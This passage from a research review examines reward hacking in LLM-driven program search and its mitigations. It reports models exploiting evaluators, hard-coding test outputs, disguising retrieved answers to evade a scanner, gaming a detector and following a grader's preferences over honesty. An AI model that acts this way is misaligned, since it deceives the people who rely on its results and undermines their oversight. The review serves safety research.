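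A later reproduction, *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (2026), found a less consistent effect. Sid Black and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute trained open models on programming-contest problems, using Olmo-3 with 7 and 32 billion parameters and GPT-OSS with 20 and 120 billion. The models consistently learned to exploit the evaluator. Some also misbehaved in other tests, especially ones that gave them a chance to disrupt a monitor or frame a colleague, but not reliably across models or runs.

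The same article reports that, in a set-up using only reinforcement learning, models learned exploits without becoming egregiously misaligned. Together with the mixed results for *School of Reward Hacks*, this suggests that broad misbehaviour depends heavily on the model and the training method. Learning the exploit was much more reproducible than broad misbehaviour.

In the reproduction, Black and colleagues also found that KL penalties could make the model's written reasoning unfaithful, meaning it no longer reflected what the model was doing. A KL anchor that makes exploits rarer may therefore also make the remaining ones harder to notice.

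A tendency to find exploits would be a serious problem in program search even if the model behaved well everywhere else, because it could return false discoveries on every new task with a weak evaluator. Good results on a general misalignment test are therefore not enough to show that a trained proposer is safe to reuse.

### Testing whether a model follows its grader

A model might exploit new evaluators because it has learned to identify what the grader rewards and do that. Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, call this reward-seeking. It is hard to detect in ordinary tests because a reward-seeking model behaves identically to one that pursues the intended task whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour.

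Their method changes what the model believes about its grader and then looks for a change in behaviour:

1. They write two sets of fictional documents. In one set, the grader rewards finishing the task at any cost, while OpenAI's leadership wants honesty. In the other set, the preferences are reversed.
2. They fine-tune one copy of the model on each set.
3. They give both copies the same task, in which the model can finish only by breaking a promise to be honest.
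4. They compare how often the two copies break the promise.

If the model follows the grader, it should break the promise more often when it believes the grader rewards finishing the task. If it follows the leadership, it should break the promise less often under that belief. The researchers put the beliefs into the weights because a model that reads about a grader's preference in its prompt may suspect a test.

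They applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 saved at different points in a reinforcement-learning run that had no safety training. Each rate comes from about 300 samples:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise: grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise: grader rewards honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late version's behavior depended much more on the grader's supposed preferences. Later versions might simply absorb the documents better. To check this, Højmark and colleagues also used harmless coding preferences, such as single or double quotation marks, and compared pairs of authorities that included a grader with pairs that didn't. Averaged over 14 coding tests, the grader's influence grew during training. When the documents gave two other authorities conflicting preferences, the balance between their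 influence changed little. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

The method also distinguished a model trained to exploit tests from an ordinary one. The change in beliefs shifted the original gpt-oss-120b's behaviour towards the grader's preference by an average of 33 percentage points, compared with 86 points for a version trained on reward hacking. This links learning exploits to a more general tendency to follow the grader's preference, at least in that model.

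Counting only explicit statements about graders would have understated the behaviour. In a separate set of tests, two versions of o3 discussed the grader in 30–32% of their transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39–42%.

The result may not hold for every model. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (2026) reports an independent researcher's attempt to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after reinforcement learning on automatically checked tasks. The effect did not appear. Olmo may have had too little training of the relevant kind, or the effect may depend on details of o3's training, and one failed reproduction isn't enough to distinguish these explanations.

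Reward-seeking also differs from exploit-finding. With a sound evaluator, a reward-seeking proposer would do what its user wanted. It becomes dangerous when it believes that the evaluator rewards something other than what the user wants. AlphaEvolve-style prompts may make such beliefs easy to form, since they show the model earlier programs with their scores and sometimes describe the evaluation. Applying the contrastive test to a proposer before and after a search would show whether training made it more responsive to the evaluator, even if the search found no exploits.

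### One problem or many

*Physics of RL* hypothesizes that more varied reinforcement learning makes reward-seeking more likely. Systems such as TTT-Discover, which train on one problem at a time, are at the least varied extreme. Van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo Research introduced a framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, that offers a way to test the hypothesis by measurement.

An invented example shows how a variety of problems could favour a general strategy. Suppose each problem has its own trick, which the model finds in 1% of attempts and which fails on every other problem. In another 0.01% of attempts, the model studies the evaluator and finds a flaw. This general strategy always works, and what the model learns about it on one problem carries over fully to the next. All other attempts fail, and the model perfectly imitates the successful ones after each round.

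In the first round, the trick is 100 times as common as the general strategy, so the general strategy makes up about 1% of the successes. That share stays the same if the next round uses the same problem. If the next round uses a new problem, the old trick is useless and the model finds the new trick only 1% of the time. The general strategy is then as common as the new trick, so it makes up half of the successes. The table shows how often the model uses the general strategy after each round.

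| Round | Same problem each time | New problem each time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 1% | 50% |
| 3 | 1% | 99% |

The example greatly exaggerates the speed, because imitation in real training is imperfect and strategies carry over only in part. Its assumptions also rule out honest success. In the toy model in *Physics of RL*, the boundary between training that produces reward-seeking and training that doesn't is roughly a straight line when the strategy's initial rarity and the variety of the training are both plotted on logarithmic scales. So each time the strategy is made ten times rarer, the variety must be multiplied by some fixed factor to stay on the boundary.

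The toy model is mathematical and does not test a proposer in an evolutionary search, so for program search it is still an inference that a proposer trained on hundreds of problems is more likely to learn to look for exploits than one trained on a single problem.

Whether varied training teaches a model to look for exploits also depends on the evaluators. Such training favours honest problem-solving too, because that also works across many problems. If only one evaluator in 50 has a flaw the model can exploit, looking for flaws will usually fail, and training will make it rarer. Variety is most dangerous when many evaluators are weak and the problems are too hard for the model to solve honestly.

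Training on one problem can still expose a model to several different flaws. If a user finds an exploit, fixes the evaluator and continues training the same weights, the old exploit stops working and the model has to find a new one. By the reasoning in the example, several rounds of this could favour a general strategy of looking for flaws. Restarting from the original weights after each repair would avoid that, as long as the user also removes the old exploits from the data.

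Two searches could show the same improvement in score even if only one of them made the proposer more likely to exploit new evaluators. Soubki and colleagues found a similar pattern in a small simulation where they kept the rewards fixed and changed only which answers had a certain trait. The reward rose identically each time, but the trait followed a different course.

### From planted exploits to discovery loops

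The main objection to applying these findings to program search is that most of the studies supplied the exploits, used chat models, or both. None of them trained a proposer in an evolutionary search:

| Study | Source of the exploits | What it tested |
|---|---|---|
| McKee-Reid and colleagues | Tasks that only an exploit could win | Exploits on new tasks |
| *School of Reward Hacks* | Prepared conversations | Exploits on new tasks, and other misbehaviour |
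| *Supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises* | Synthetic tasks with minor harm | More harmful exploits on new tasks |
| EleutherAI | Coding problems with 26 types of exploit | Exploits on other coding problems |
| Çağatan and Zhao | Flaws built into grid worlds | The effect of training on flawed rewards |
| Hu and colleagues | Documents describing three exploits, then reinforcement learning | The same exploits on new problems |
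| MacDiarmid and colleagues | Documents or prompts describing exploits, then reinforcement learning | Misbehaviour in other settings |
| Højmark and colleagues | o3's own training, and a model trained to hack | Sensitivity to the grader's preferences |

The objection is strongest against using these studies to estimate how often the problem will arise. In a real search, the proposer may never find an exploit, or honest programs may greatly outnumber exploits in its training data. Giving a model knowledge of exploits also makes them easier to find. In Hu and colleagues' study, models trained with reinforcement learning but without the documents produced almost no exploits for other models to copy.

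The objection is weaker once a search has found an exploit that scores well, because the archive can then produce training data almost as concentrated as the planted examples. In Oved and colleagues' worst run, the proposer was frozen, but training it on the top programs would have meant training almost entirely on exploits. Those examples would all have used the same exploit on the same task, however, whereas *School of Reward Hacks* covers 35 types of task, so the hypothesis about varied training implies less generalization.

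In ThetaEvolve's transfer test, training on circle packing improved search on two other tasks. This is one piece of evidence from a real discovery loop that what a model learns on one task can carry over to others. But the test measured useful search ability, so it can't show whether a tendency to find exploits would carry over in the same way.

The evidence on kernel optimization has a similar gap. The organizers who approved TTT-Discover's winning kernel reviewed the finished program but did not measure whether the trained weights would produce more exploits on another kernel task.

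A researcher could test this directly using the third autocorrelation inequality, for which ThetaEvolve corrected AlphaEvolve's evaluator. They could train one copy of a proposer with the flawed evaluator and another with the corrected one, keeping everything else the same. Both copies would then work from empty archives on new tasks with different known flaws. If the first copy produced more exploits than both the second copy and the original model, that would be evidence that a discovery loop had created a tendency to find exploits.

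## What outlasts a search run and reaches later models

A search with a frozen proposer does not change the model, but it produces programs, scores and prompts that someone can use to train another model. That model could then learn an exploit that was confined to the archive during the run.

### Search records as training data

In the clearest documented case, *Evolution Fine-Tuning* (June 2026), Lee, Kim and colleagues ran OpenEvolve with a frozen 397-billion-parameter Qwen model on 371 optimization tasks, then trained the much smaller Finch models to imitate the larger model's edits. A forerunner, *Large Language Models As Evolution Strategies* (2024), reports small but consistent gains from fine-tuning a small PaLM model on the records of a simple hill-climbing algorithm.

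The tasks came from existing benchmarks and included programming contests, numerical routines, kernels and problems from the AlphaEvolve paper. Each record covers one step of a search. The small model receives what the large one saw (the task, the parent program, earlier attempts with their scores, and the evaluator's feedback) and learns to write the program that the large one wrote. Lee and colleagues narrowed the records down in stages:

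| Stage | Records left |
|---|---|
| All recorded steps | 172,997 |
| Without evaluator errors and steps with no measurable score change | 166,676 |
| Without steps that broke a working program or left a broken one broken | 165,101 |
| Without very long records | 156,731 |
| Only steps that raised the score | 61,802 |
| Only one run per task, on the 355 training tasks | 30,445 |

None of these filters checks for exploits, though some remove exploits that the evaluator had already caught. For example, 605 of the discarded records had an error message in place of a score, such as a warning that the value a program reported differed from the one the evaluator computed. But an exploit that the evaluator missed would count as an improvement, and the Finch models learn from improvements. Lee and colleagues mention reward hacking only as a possible misuse of their models and advise users to audit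 their scoring functions.

Keeping only the steps that raise the score also removes many copies of an exploit, because an edit that preserves an exploit without improving it leaves the score unchanged. The edit that first introduced the exploit did raise the score, so the filtered data still contains examples of turning a legitimate program into one that uses an exploit.

Lee and colleagues do not say how many exploits the collection contains, and there may be few. The third autocorrelation inequality is one task to check, because AlphaEvolve's published evaluator for it contained the error that ThetaEvolve corrected. The task description does not make clear which version Lee and colleagues used. If they used the original, some of the "improvements" could be functions that score well only because of the error.

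Even a small share of exploits in the training data can increase reward hacking later. *Countdown-Code* (2026) reports an experiment in which small models learned from about 15,600 examples written by another model and then went through reinforcement learning. Only 1.2% of the examples showed reward hacking, but they strongly increased it during reinforcement learning. Some models did not exploit the reward at that level, but most of those began to when the researchers raised the share to 5% without changing the size of the data set.

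In the Finch data, 1.2% would be about 365 examples. The average task supplied 86, so four or five tasks with badly flawed evaluators could be enough. The comparison is rough because the effect in *Countdown-Code* appeared only after further reinforcement learning, on a different kind of task.

How a student model learns from its teacher may also matter. In *OPD Before RL* (2026), one model first imitated answers that a teacher had written to satisfy a grading rubric. Another learned by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes the answers and the teacher guides it. Both were then trained by reinforcement learning against the rubric. By step 600, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of the first model's answers for language such as claims to have met the rubric, compared with 1.7% of the second's. When a judge regraded the flagged answers and gave no credit for such claims, the first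 model's overall score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, while the second's barely changed. Evolution Fine-Tuning also uses direct imitation, but of programs rather than written answers.

### What the Finch models learned

Lee and colleagues tested the models on 22 tasks held out of training. They froze each Finch model, ran it inside OpenEvolve for 100 rounds, and compared it with the Qwen model it was trained from. The table gives the average gain on ten tasks in mathematics, algorithms and computer systems, and the average score on six programming-contest problems.

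| Model size | Average gain, ten tasks | Contest score: original, Finch |
|---|---|---|
| 2 billion | 1.6% | 0.0, 6.1 |
| 4 billion | 3.4% | 14.5, 32.0 |
| 8 billion | 3.2% | 24.2, 24.6 |
| 9 billion | 10.2% | 32.5, 46.0 |

The largest model's average gain of 10.2% depends heavily on circle packing, where its score rose by 65%. Its median gain on the ten tasks was about 2%. The 4-billion-parameter model's average includes a 62% fall on the Hadamard task and a 74% rise on transaction scheduling.

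The small model scored 4,762, while GPT-5 scored 4,237 in the same search system and the 9-billion-parameter Finch scored 3,636. The result could be a real discovery, or it could be an exploit like Oved and colleagues' fivefold one, which was in a task of this kind. The score alone isn't enough to tell which, and Lee and colleagues, who list the result among their largest gains, do not describe inspecting the program.

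Some test tasks also closely resemble tasks in the collection. For instance, the tests include the first and second autocorrelation inequalities, and the collection includes the third. Still, some skill evidently carried over to new problems. Increasing the number of training tasks from 15 to 355 improved held-out performance by 14.1% on average. On one test task, the 9-billion-parameter model rewrote an image-filtering routine to use a different numerical library, and Lee and colleagues think it learned to do this from unrelated tasks in the training records. If a model can learn a programming habit from search records and use it elsewhere, it could perhaps learn to exploit evaluators in the same way.

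Later training can make the earlier practice almost irrelevant to the final score. After test-time training on Erdős's minimum overlap problem, the 8-billion-parameter Finch scored 0.380948 and the original Qwen model scored 0.380956, where lower is better. TTT-Discover had already achieved a slightly lower score with a Qwen model of the same size.

None of these tests measures whether the Finch models produce more exploits than the Qwen models they came from. Other researchers could test this, because the collection and the weights are public. According to the model card, minnesotanlp's *Finch 9B*, the licence also allows others to reuse the records, so any exploits among them could enter the training data of other groups' models.

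### Published programs and distillation

Winning programs can also reach later models through the open web. Google published AlphaEvolve's mathematical constructions in a notebook, and companies that gather code and text for pretraining could collect such files. No one appears to have publicly traced an exploit from a search into a model's pretraining data. The closest evidence is Hu and colleagues' finding that models trained on documents about exploits used them after reinforcement learning. Public descriptions of an exploit might similarly make it easier to find in later training.

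Published results reach other searches more directly. The example prompt for Finch includes AlphaEvolve's circle-packing score, and ThetaEvolve's developers used AlphaEvolve's best solution to the first autocorrelation inequality as a starting point. *ThetaEvolve* reports that when the search started instead from a weaker program supplied by AlphaEvolve's developers, an 8-billion-parameter model took about 50 steps to find a function whose curve closely resembled AlphaEvolve's. A later model that writes a program similar to a published one may therefore have found it independently.

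A more deliberate route would be distillation, which trains one model to reproduce what another model, or a model with a search around it, can do. Novikov and colleagues suggest, as a future step, distilling AlphaEvolve's improved performance into the next generation of base models, which they expect would also improve the next AlphaEvolve. They don't report having done this.

Novikov and colleagues report that AlphaEvolve sped up Gemini's training by finding a better rule for dividing large matrix multiplications into blocks. The rule made an important kernel 23% faster on average and cut total training time by 1%. It changes how the hardware carries out the multiplication but not the mathematical operation, so it did not teach Gemini anything about AlphaEvolve's programs. In a May 2026 update, they list synthetic data generation among the system's uses but do not say that anyone trained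 Gemini on AlphaEvolve's search results.

### Memories and skill libraries

Some systems carry lessons from one run to the next as text, without training the model. A memory stores past attempts or notes about them. A skill library stores procedures, often with code, which an agent loads when it needs them. *On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) distinguishes memories that stay fixed after deployment from those that keep growing.

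Such stores can improve a frozen model. In *Memento-Skills* (2026), a library of evolving skills raised accuracy on two broad benchmarks by 13.7 and 20.8 percentage points over a simpler memory system. *Skill Transfer* (2026) describes rewriting a strong agent's skills until a weaker agent can use them, which it calls "training-free distillation".

Saved strategies can also make a model less safe. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent with frozen weights worked on real software bugs for three rounds and wrote down the strategies it had learned. When then asked for harmful code, the agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies in its prompt and 54.4% with them. The success rate of the attacks rose from 0.6% to 20.6%. Text from one kind of task can therefore change a model's behaviour on a very different one, as training can.

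A second experiment came closer to reward hacking. Shao and colleagues wrote 40 short histories of an agent's actions and the feedback it received in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. They gave each history to a frozen model along with a new request. In more than 60% of cases, leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeated actions that had earned good feedback, even at the expense of the user or the business. For example, a service agent might offer a refund the customer hadn't asked for. Because the researchers wrote the histories, the result doesn't show how often an agent would build up such a memory on its own, but they saw similar behaviour in simulated conversations.

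*Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) gives a plausible mechanism. The agent stores the attempts that got good feedback and later retrieves the ones most similar to its current task, so a shortcut that worked under one kind of evaluation becomes a general strategy. An archive does something similar within a run, but a memory can carry the shortcut to other tasks. *ANCHOR* (2026) treats such behaviour as reward hacking caused by memory. *MemEvoBench* (2026) cites earlier work in which memory errors grew because agents reinforced their mistakes by following past experience.

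Shao and colleagues also tested models that had trained on self-generated tasks. All of these models became less safe, and safety declined gradually in the two that were tracked over 200 training steps. These experiments used different models and mostly different tests from the memory experiments, so the results can't show which method reduces safety more.

Text is much easier to inspect than weights, but reading it may not reveal a safety problem. A debugging strategy can look harmless and still make an agent less likely to refuse a harmful request. The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns against treating improved performance from a memory or skill as evidence that it is safe.

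Text is also easier to delete than something a model has learned, since an operator can remove one bad entry and keep using the rest of the store. But the operator must also find any copies that other agents received.

A text store affects only the calls that include it, while a change in the weights is present on every call. In *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026), a memory built from failures on 16 tasks raised success on 86 new tasks by 9 to 17 percentage points. In most versions, the agent used the memory on nearly all the new tasks. The one version in which it never used the memory was also the only one that failed to beat an empty memory. The memory also didn't help where the remaining failures were of a different kind.

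### How long an adapter lasts

Lee and colleagues describe the weight updates from test-time training as "discarded once the task is solved". If an operator does delete an adapter after one problem, anything the adapter learned about exploits is lost, but the programs, the archive and any notes remain, as they would after a run with a frozen model.

An operator can also keep the adapter and load it for the next problem. This may improve the next search, as ThetaEvolve's transfer test suggests, but it could also carry over a tendency to find exploits. Training the adapter further on each new problem also gives it the kind of varied training that may favour general reward-seeking. If the operator merges the adapter into the base weights, every later model built from those weights inherits the change.

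A deleted adapter can still influence a later model through its saved answers. Suppose training on one problem raises a proposer's exploit rate from 0.1% to 40%. Deleting the adapter brings the rate back to 0.1%. But if the operator has saved 1,000 answers generated with the adapter, a later model trained on them learns from about 400 exploits, compared with about one if the original model had generated the answers. How far the exploiting would spread to other problems depends on how the later model generalizes, as with any training data.

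### Tendencies a frozen model already has

A frozen proposer keeps whatever it learned in earlier training. Most current models were trained with reinforcement learning before their use in a search loop, and that training may have rewarded exploits.

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 models on jobs such as cleaning data, investigating logs and speeding up code. Models could solve each job honestly or take shortcuts, such as reading files meant for the grader or inventing an intermediate result. Automatic rules identified exploits from the activity logs. A manual check confirmed exploits in 47 of 50 flagged runs and found none in 50 unflagged runs.

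The most informative comparison is between DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which share the same architecture and pretraining. After pretraining, DeepSeek-V3 learned mainly by imitating examples, while DeepSeek-R1-Zero went straight to reinforcement learning.

| | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1-Zero |
|---|---|---|
| Exploit rate, standard tasks | 0.6% | 13.9% |
| 95% confidence interval | 0.1–2.6% | 10.0–18.5% |
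| Exploit rate, harder versions | 3.9% | 22.3% |
| Task success | 77.8% | 81.2% |

A gap this large is very unlikely to be due to chance, and the models share the same architecture and pretraining, so the cause is probably in the later training. Thaman also reports a gap in each of the four groups of tasks, but those figures are harder to interpret. V3's rates there are between 0.4% and 0.8%, yet a single exploit among the roughly 60 steps tested per group would give a rate above 1.5%. The reported rates may be weighted or pooled averages.

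As Thaman acknowledges, the comparison can't show that reinforcement learning alone caused the difference, because the two models differed in all their training after the base model they share. The comparison also lacks an exploit rate for that base model. A rate of 0.5% would mean that R1-Zero's training raised it, while a rate of 12% would mean that most of the gap came from V3's training suppressing exploits.

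Results from other companies point the same way but are weaker evidence, because the models within each company differ in many other ways. GPT-4o had an exploit rate of 0.9%, while OpenAI's o3, which relies much more on reinforcement learning, had 11.8%. Thaman found a difference in the same direction at Anthropic and Google. Claude Opus 4.5 had the highest success rate and no exploits on the standard tasks, so a capable model can have a low exploit rate. A stronger causal test would train copies of one base model with and without reinforcement learning, keep the data and compute as similar as possible, and measure the base model too.

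Someone choosing a proposer can use the difference without knowing its cause. If those rates applied to a program search, 20 independent attempts would include at least one exploit about 11% of the time with V3 and 95% of the time with R1-Zero.

A low exploit rate on easy tasks may not hold on hard ones. Thaman made harder versions of the tasks that required more honest work but offered the same opportunities for exploits, and the exploit rate rose for all 13 models. Claude Opus 4.5 went from 0% to 1.2% and Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 0% to 1.8%. These two increases are too small to be conclusive individually, but the pattern across all the models is clear. Open research problems are usually much harder than the benchmark's tasks, so a proposer that produces few or no exploits on a standard test could still produce them when used for discovery.

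## Keeping exploits out of the weights

An exploit enters a proposer's weights only if it scores well, survives in the archive and becomes a training example. An operator can try to block it at any of these points, change what the model learns from it, or test the trained model and discard that model if it has learned the exploit. The earliest safeguards also help frozen searches, but the later ones matter only if someone trains a model on the results.

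### Stricter evaluators and restricted access

The most direct safeguard is to keep the scoring code and the answers out of reach. In *Evo-Bench*, Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026) measured how well nine models could improve a harness. Each model, the "evolver", rewrote the harness of a second, fixed model, which then used it for tasks such as web research and office work. The evolver could see failed attempts, scores and even correct answers on 160 practice tasks, so it had many chances to cheat. The researchers used three controls:

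1. **Separation.** The fixed model worked in its own sandbox with a read-only copy of the harness and a version of the task without answers. The scoring code stayed outside. The final test used 448 other tasks and began only after the harness could no longer change.
2. **Scanning.** Some tasks required web access, so a scanner searched whatever the web and shell tools returned for known benchmark answers. A confirmed match set the score of that attempt to zero.
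3. **Audit.** A Codex-based reviewer read the complete records, looking for retrieved answers that a model had disguised to get past the scanner.

The audit caught one model, MiniMax M3, evading the scanner, so scanning alone was not enough. Huang and colleagues give no error rates for the audit, so it may have missed other cases. HarnessTTT restricts its generated tools in a similar way. Neither system's access controls help if the scoring formula is wrong.

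Held-out tests can catch some of those errors. *EvilGenie* (Gabor, Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2026) gave coding agents 154 hard programming problems in folders where the agents could read and edit the tests. The researchers held back 30% of the tests for each problem, up to ten, and also had a language model judge the final programs. A person reviewed every flagged program. On the 145 problems with sound tests, GPT-5 as judge raised one false alarm and missed no known exploit. The sample of 308 submissions included only 12 confirmed exploits, so the judge's true error rate could be considerably higher.

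The held-out tests added little beyond the judge. They rejected six of Claude Code's programs that had passed the visible tests: one exploit, three "heuristic" programs and two honest attempts. A heuristic program gives the right output for many tests without solving the problem, for example by always returning 0 for large inputs. Three other heuristic programs passed every test.

A search only needs to stop exploits from winning. On the problems with sound tests, only one exploit passed the held-out tests, and in that case Gemini had edited the test script but also written a correct program. Held-out tests are therefore useful for filtering winners, though a judge finds more of the suspicious programs.

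The other nine problems had faulty tests that rejected some correct answers. Codex hard-coded expected outputs on 44% of these problems, compared with 0.7% of those with sound tests, and Claude Code did so on 33%, compared with 2.1%. The 44% represents only four programs, but the difference is large. Running a known correct program through the evaluator before a search is an easy way to find this fault.

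Adding more visible tests has less predictable results. In *SpecBench*, Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026) had agents build large programs such as databases and compilers. The visible tests checked one feature at a time, and the held-out tests combined features. Adding combinations to the visible tests cut the difference between the visible and held-out pass rates from 35 to 9 percentage points for an SQL database, but raised it by 25 points for a C compiler. On several other tasks, the difference barely changed.

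### Checking programs before they become parents

If the evaluator accepts an exploit, a second check can still stop the search from building on it. In Vesper, the system from *Effective Harness Engineering for Algorithm Discovery with Coding Agents*, a separate agent reads each scored program, and any program it flags as an exploit cannot become a parent. The researchers tested Vesper on circle packing, giving each version two runs and 40 million tokens. In some versions, the agents could also query a database of past attempts.

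| Proposer | Past attempts visible | Programs flagged | Best valid score with the check | Best valid score without it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 16.6% | 2.63110 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 7.8% | 2.63599 | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | Yes | 0% | 2.61232 | 2.63598 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-mini | No | 0% | 2.62721 | 2.63586 |

Without the check, the stronger model's runs produced exploits that scored above 10 billion, while the best known packings score about 2.636. The last column excludes all scores above 3. In that column, the check never improved the best score and lowered it in three of the four comparisons. Part of the reason may be that, with the check, the stronger model wrote about a quarter fewer programs within the same token budget.

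The simple limit of 3 did as well as the agent only because people already know roughly how good a packing can be. On an open problem without a known limit, a program that scores slightly too well would pass. The check may also be worth running if someone plans to train on the archive, because a single score of 10 billion could dominate any training that weights examples by score.

The paper does not measure how many flags were wrong or how many exploits the checker missed, so nobody can calculate how far the check lowers the propagation factor. The checker was always the smaller model, even when it reviewed the stronger model's code. It flagged about twice as large a share of the stronger model's code when that model's agents could read past attempts. With two runs per version, the difference could be chance, but the agents could also have used exploits that the checker had missed as examples.

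### Filtering the training data

An operator who finds an exploit after a run has to remove more than that program before training. Its descendants may contain the same code, and so may programs generated from prompts that included it as an example. If the archive records parents and prompts, the operator can trace these programs and rescore them with a repaired evaluator, so that any that don't use the exploit can be kept.

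A good filter can still leave too many exploits. If 10% of the winning programs are exploits, and a filter removes 90% of them along with 5% of the legitimate programs, exploits still make up about 1.2% of what remains. In *Countdown-Code*, the same share strongly increased later reward hacking.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) argues that more detailed logs of the training run can't identify exploits that the evaluator accepts. If the evaluator accepts programs A and B and one of them is an exploit, the run produces the same prompts, scores, probabilities and gradients whichever one it is. A filter therefore needs a source of information about correctness other than the evaluator, such as held-out tests, a proof or a person who understands the task.

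Training only on answers correctly labeled as honest may not stop a model from learning to exploit tests. *Training a Reward Hacker Despite Perfect Labels* (2025) gave GPT-4o-mini coding problems in which one visible test was wrong, so a program could pass every test only by including a special case for that one. A system prompt told the model to pass the tests even if it had to add special cases, and 28% of its answers did so. The researchers then used a judge and hand checks to select 146 honest answers, and fine-tuned the model on them without the system prompt. The model's exploit rate on new problems of the same kind rose, but it fell when the system prompt was left in the training examples.

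The proposed explanation is that the honest answers included the model's reasoning, so fine-tuning reinforced that reasoning along with the honest programs. The model mentioned the tests in half of the reasoning passages, stated an intention to pass them in 32% and noted that one was wrong in 20%. The training examples no longer contained the instruction that had prompted this reasoning, so the model learned to reason this way by default, and on new problems the reasoning sometimes led to an exploit.

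The same data also raised GPT-4o's exploit rate. GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1-mini started with high rates, and the data lowered them, but less than training with the system prompt did. Because the effect carries over between different models, it is unlikely to come only from hidden statistical traces of GPT-4o-mini in the data. However, the researchers did not test training on the programs alone, which would show more directly whether the reasoning was responsible.

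A program search could create a similar mismatch. A proposer might write a legitimate program in response to a long prompt full of exploits and their scores, and an operator might then train on that program paired with a much shorter prompt. Removing every exploit from the answers would not remove reasoning influenced by the exploits.

*Steering RL Training* describes a related problem in reinforcement learning. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model solved programming problems, but a flaw in the evaluator let a program replace the function that ran the tests. After training without safeguards, the model exploited the flaw on 79% of new problems, compared with about 0% before training. The researchers then used a perfect detector to identify exploits. When they left every exploit out of the weight updates, the exploit rate was still 0.9%, while penalizing exploits kept it at about 0%. Without the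 penalty, the model could still earn rewards for correct programs that also tried to replace the test function, and these attempts became more common.

With simulated detectors that were 70% and 90% accurate, penalties reduced exploits more than removal did, but they also hurt programming performance more. A real detector based on the model's internal activity was 80% accurate during training, and penalties based on it brought exploits to 0%, possibly because it picked up early signs of an exploit. A language-model judge did worse, and its accuracy fell from 67% on prepared examples to about 50% during training. In some runs, the model learned to exploit flaws in the detector. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) also reports that judges were hard to calibrate without examples from the training environment.

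### Inoculation prompting

Inoculation prompting leaves exploits in the training data but adds an instruction to each training prompt that asks for the exploit, such as a request for code that works only on the visible test. The model should learn to produce exploits only when asked, and users of the trained model leave the instruction out. According to *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026), the method moves the triggers for the behaviour outside the range of ordinary prompts.

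A simple calculation suggests why training with an instruction that asks for the exploit can help keep it out of the weights. Suppose a proposer writes either an exploit, with probability p, or an honest program. A training step on the exploit raises its log-odds in proportion to 1 − p. If p is 0.01 with an ordinary prompt, this factor is 0.99. If p is 0.9 with the instruction, the factor is only 0.1, because the model already does most of what the example would teach it. Some of the remaining change also strengthens the model's response to the instruction.

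In *Inoculation Prompting*, Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model entirely on programs that hard-coded the answer to a visible test. With two of four inoculation prompts, the trained model wrote more correct programs than the original, probably because it still learned to follow instructions and write valid code. Unrelated instructions worked much less well. In four of five cases, across several kinds of unwanted behaviour, instructions that drew out the behaviour more strongly before training tended to prevent it better afterwards (correlations between 0.57 and 0.90), which fits the calculation above.

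The method can be sensitive to wording. Changing "Behave as if" to "Respond as if" made one instruction against sycophancy much less effective. Inoculating honest examples caused no significant loss of performance on the tasks themselves, so an operator may not need to know which examples are exploits. But it weakened general instruction-following in a model trained on Reddit discussions.

Africa and Holmes (2026) measured another side effect in *Neologism Inoculation Prompting*. Anyone who types the training instruction, or something like it, can bring the behaviour back. Their alternative replaces the instruction with a new token that they remove from the model after training, so users can't type it. The table gives the percentage of answers to new programming problems that contained hard-coded results.

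| Model | No safeguard | English instruction: ordinary prompts, on request | Removed token: ordinary prompts, on request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-27B | 96.3 | 4.9, 75.6 | 4.4, 29.7 |
| Gemma-4-31B | 98.5 | 5.3, 80.1 | 5.4, 73.7 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 87.1 | 5.7, 80.9 | 5.6, 10.4 |

With ordinary prompts, the instruction and token versions both worked very well. Their training data also included clean examples, so the instruction or token may not account for the whole effect. When asked to hard-code, the token version did so less often than the original model in all three cases. But the token hides the learned behaviour without deleting it, and it failed to prevent sycophancy or harassment.

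The behaviour could return during program search even without a malicious user, because a prompt that contains several high-scoring exploits may resemble the inoculation instruction closely enough to trigger it. A warning might not prevent this, since Africa and Holmes cite work in which statements similar in form to the instruction triggered misbehaviour even when they meant the opposite.

Africa and Holmes also tested GRAFT, a method that sends the updates from flagged examples into separate parameters and deletes those parameters after training. GRAFT reduced Gemma's hard-coding to about 2%, even when the prompt requested it, but only 32% of the model's programs were correct, compared with 67% after inoculation with an English instruction. The Qwen run failed.

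Inoculation has had mixed results in reinforcement learning. In *Countdown-Code*, two Qwen models exploited the evaluator almost every time during inoculated training and almost never after the instruction was removed. In *Steering RL Training*, inoculation gave only modest protection, varied widely between runs and reduced programming performance. Anthropic has used inoculation in high-risk parts of Claude Opus 4.6's training, after MacDiarmid and colleagues found that it limited wider misbehaviour. *Shallow Beliefs* (2026) reports that teaching a model through synthetic documents does not give the same protection.

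Inoculation also has a drawback for test-time training, where the run exists to produce the programs written during training. An instruction that makes almost every program an exploit might protect the weights but ruin the search.

### Recontextualisation

Recontextualisation, which Azarbal and colleagues proposed in 2025, avoids this drawback by using different prompts for writing and for training:

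```
a  ~  π_θ(· | d, instruction not to exploit)        write the answer
train on log π_θ(a | d, permission to exploit)      learn from it
```

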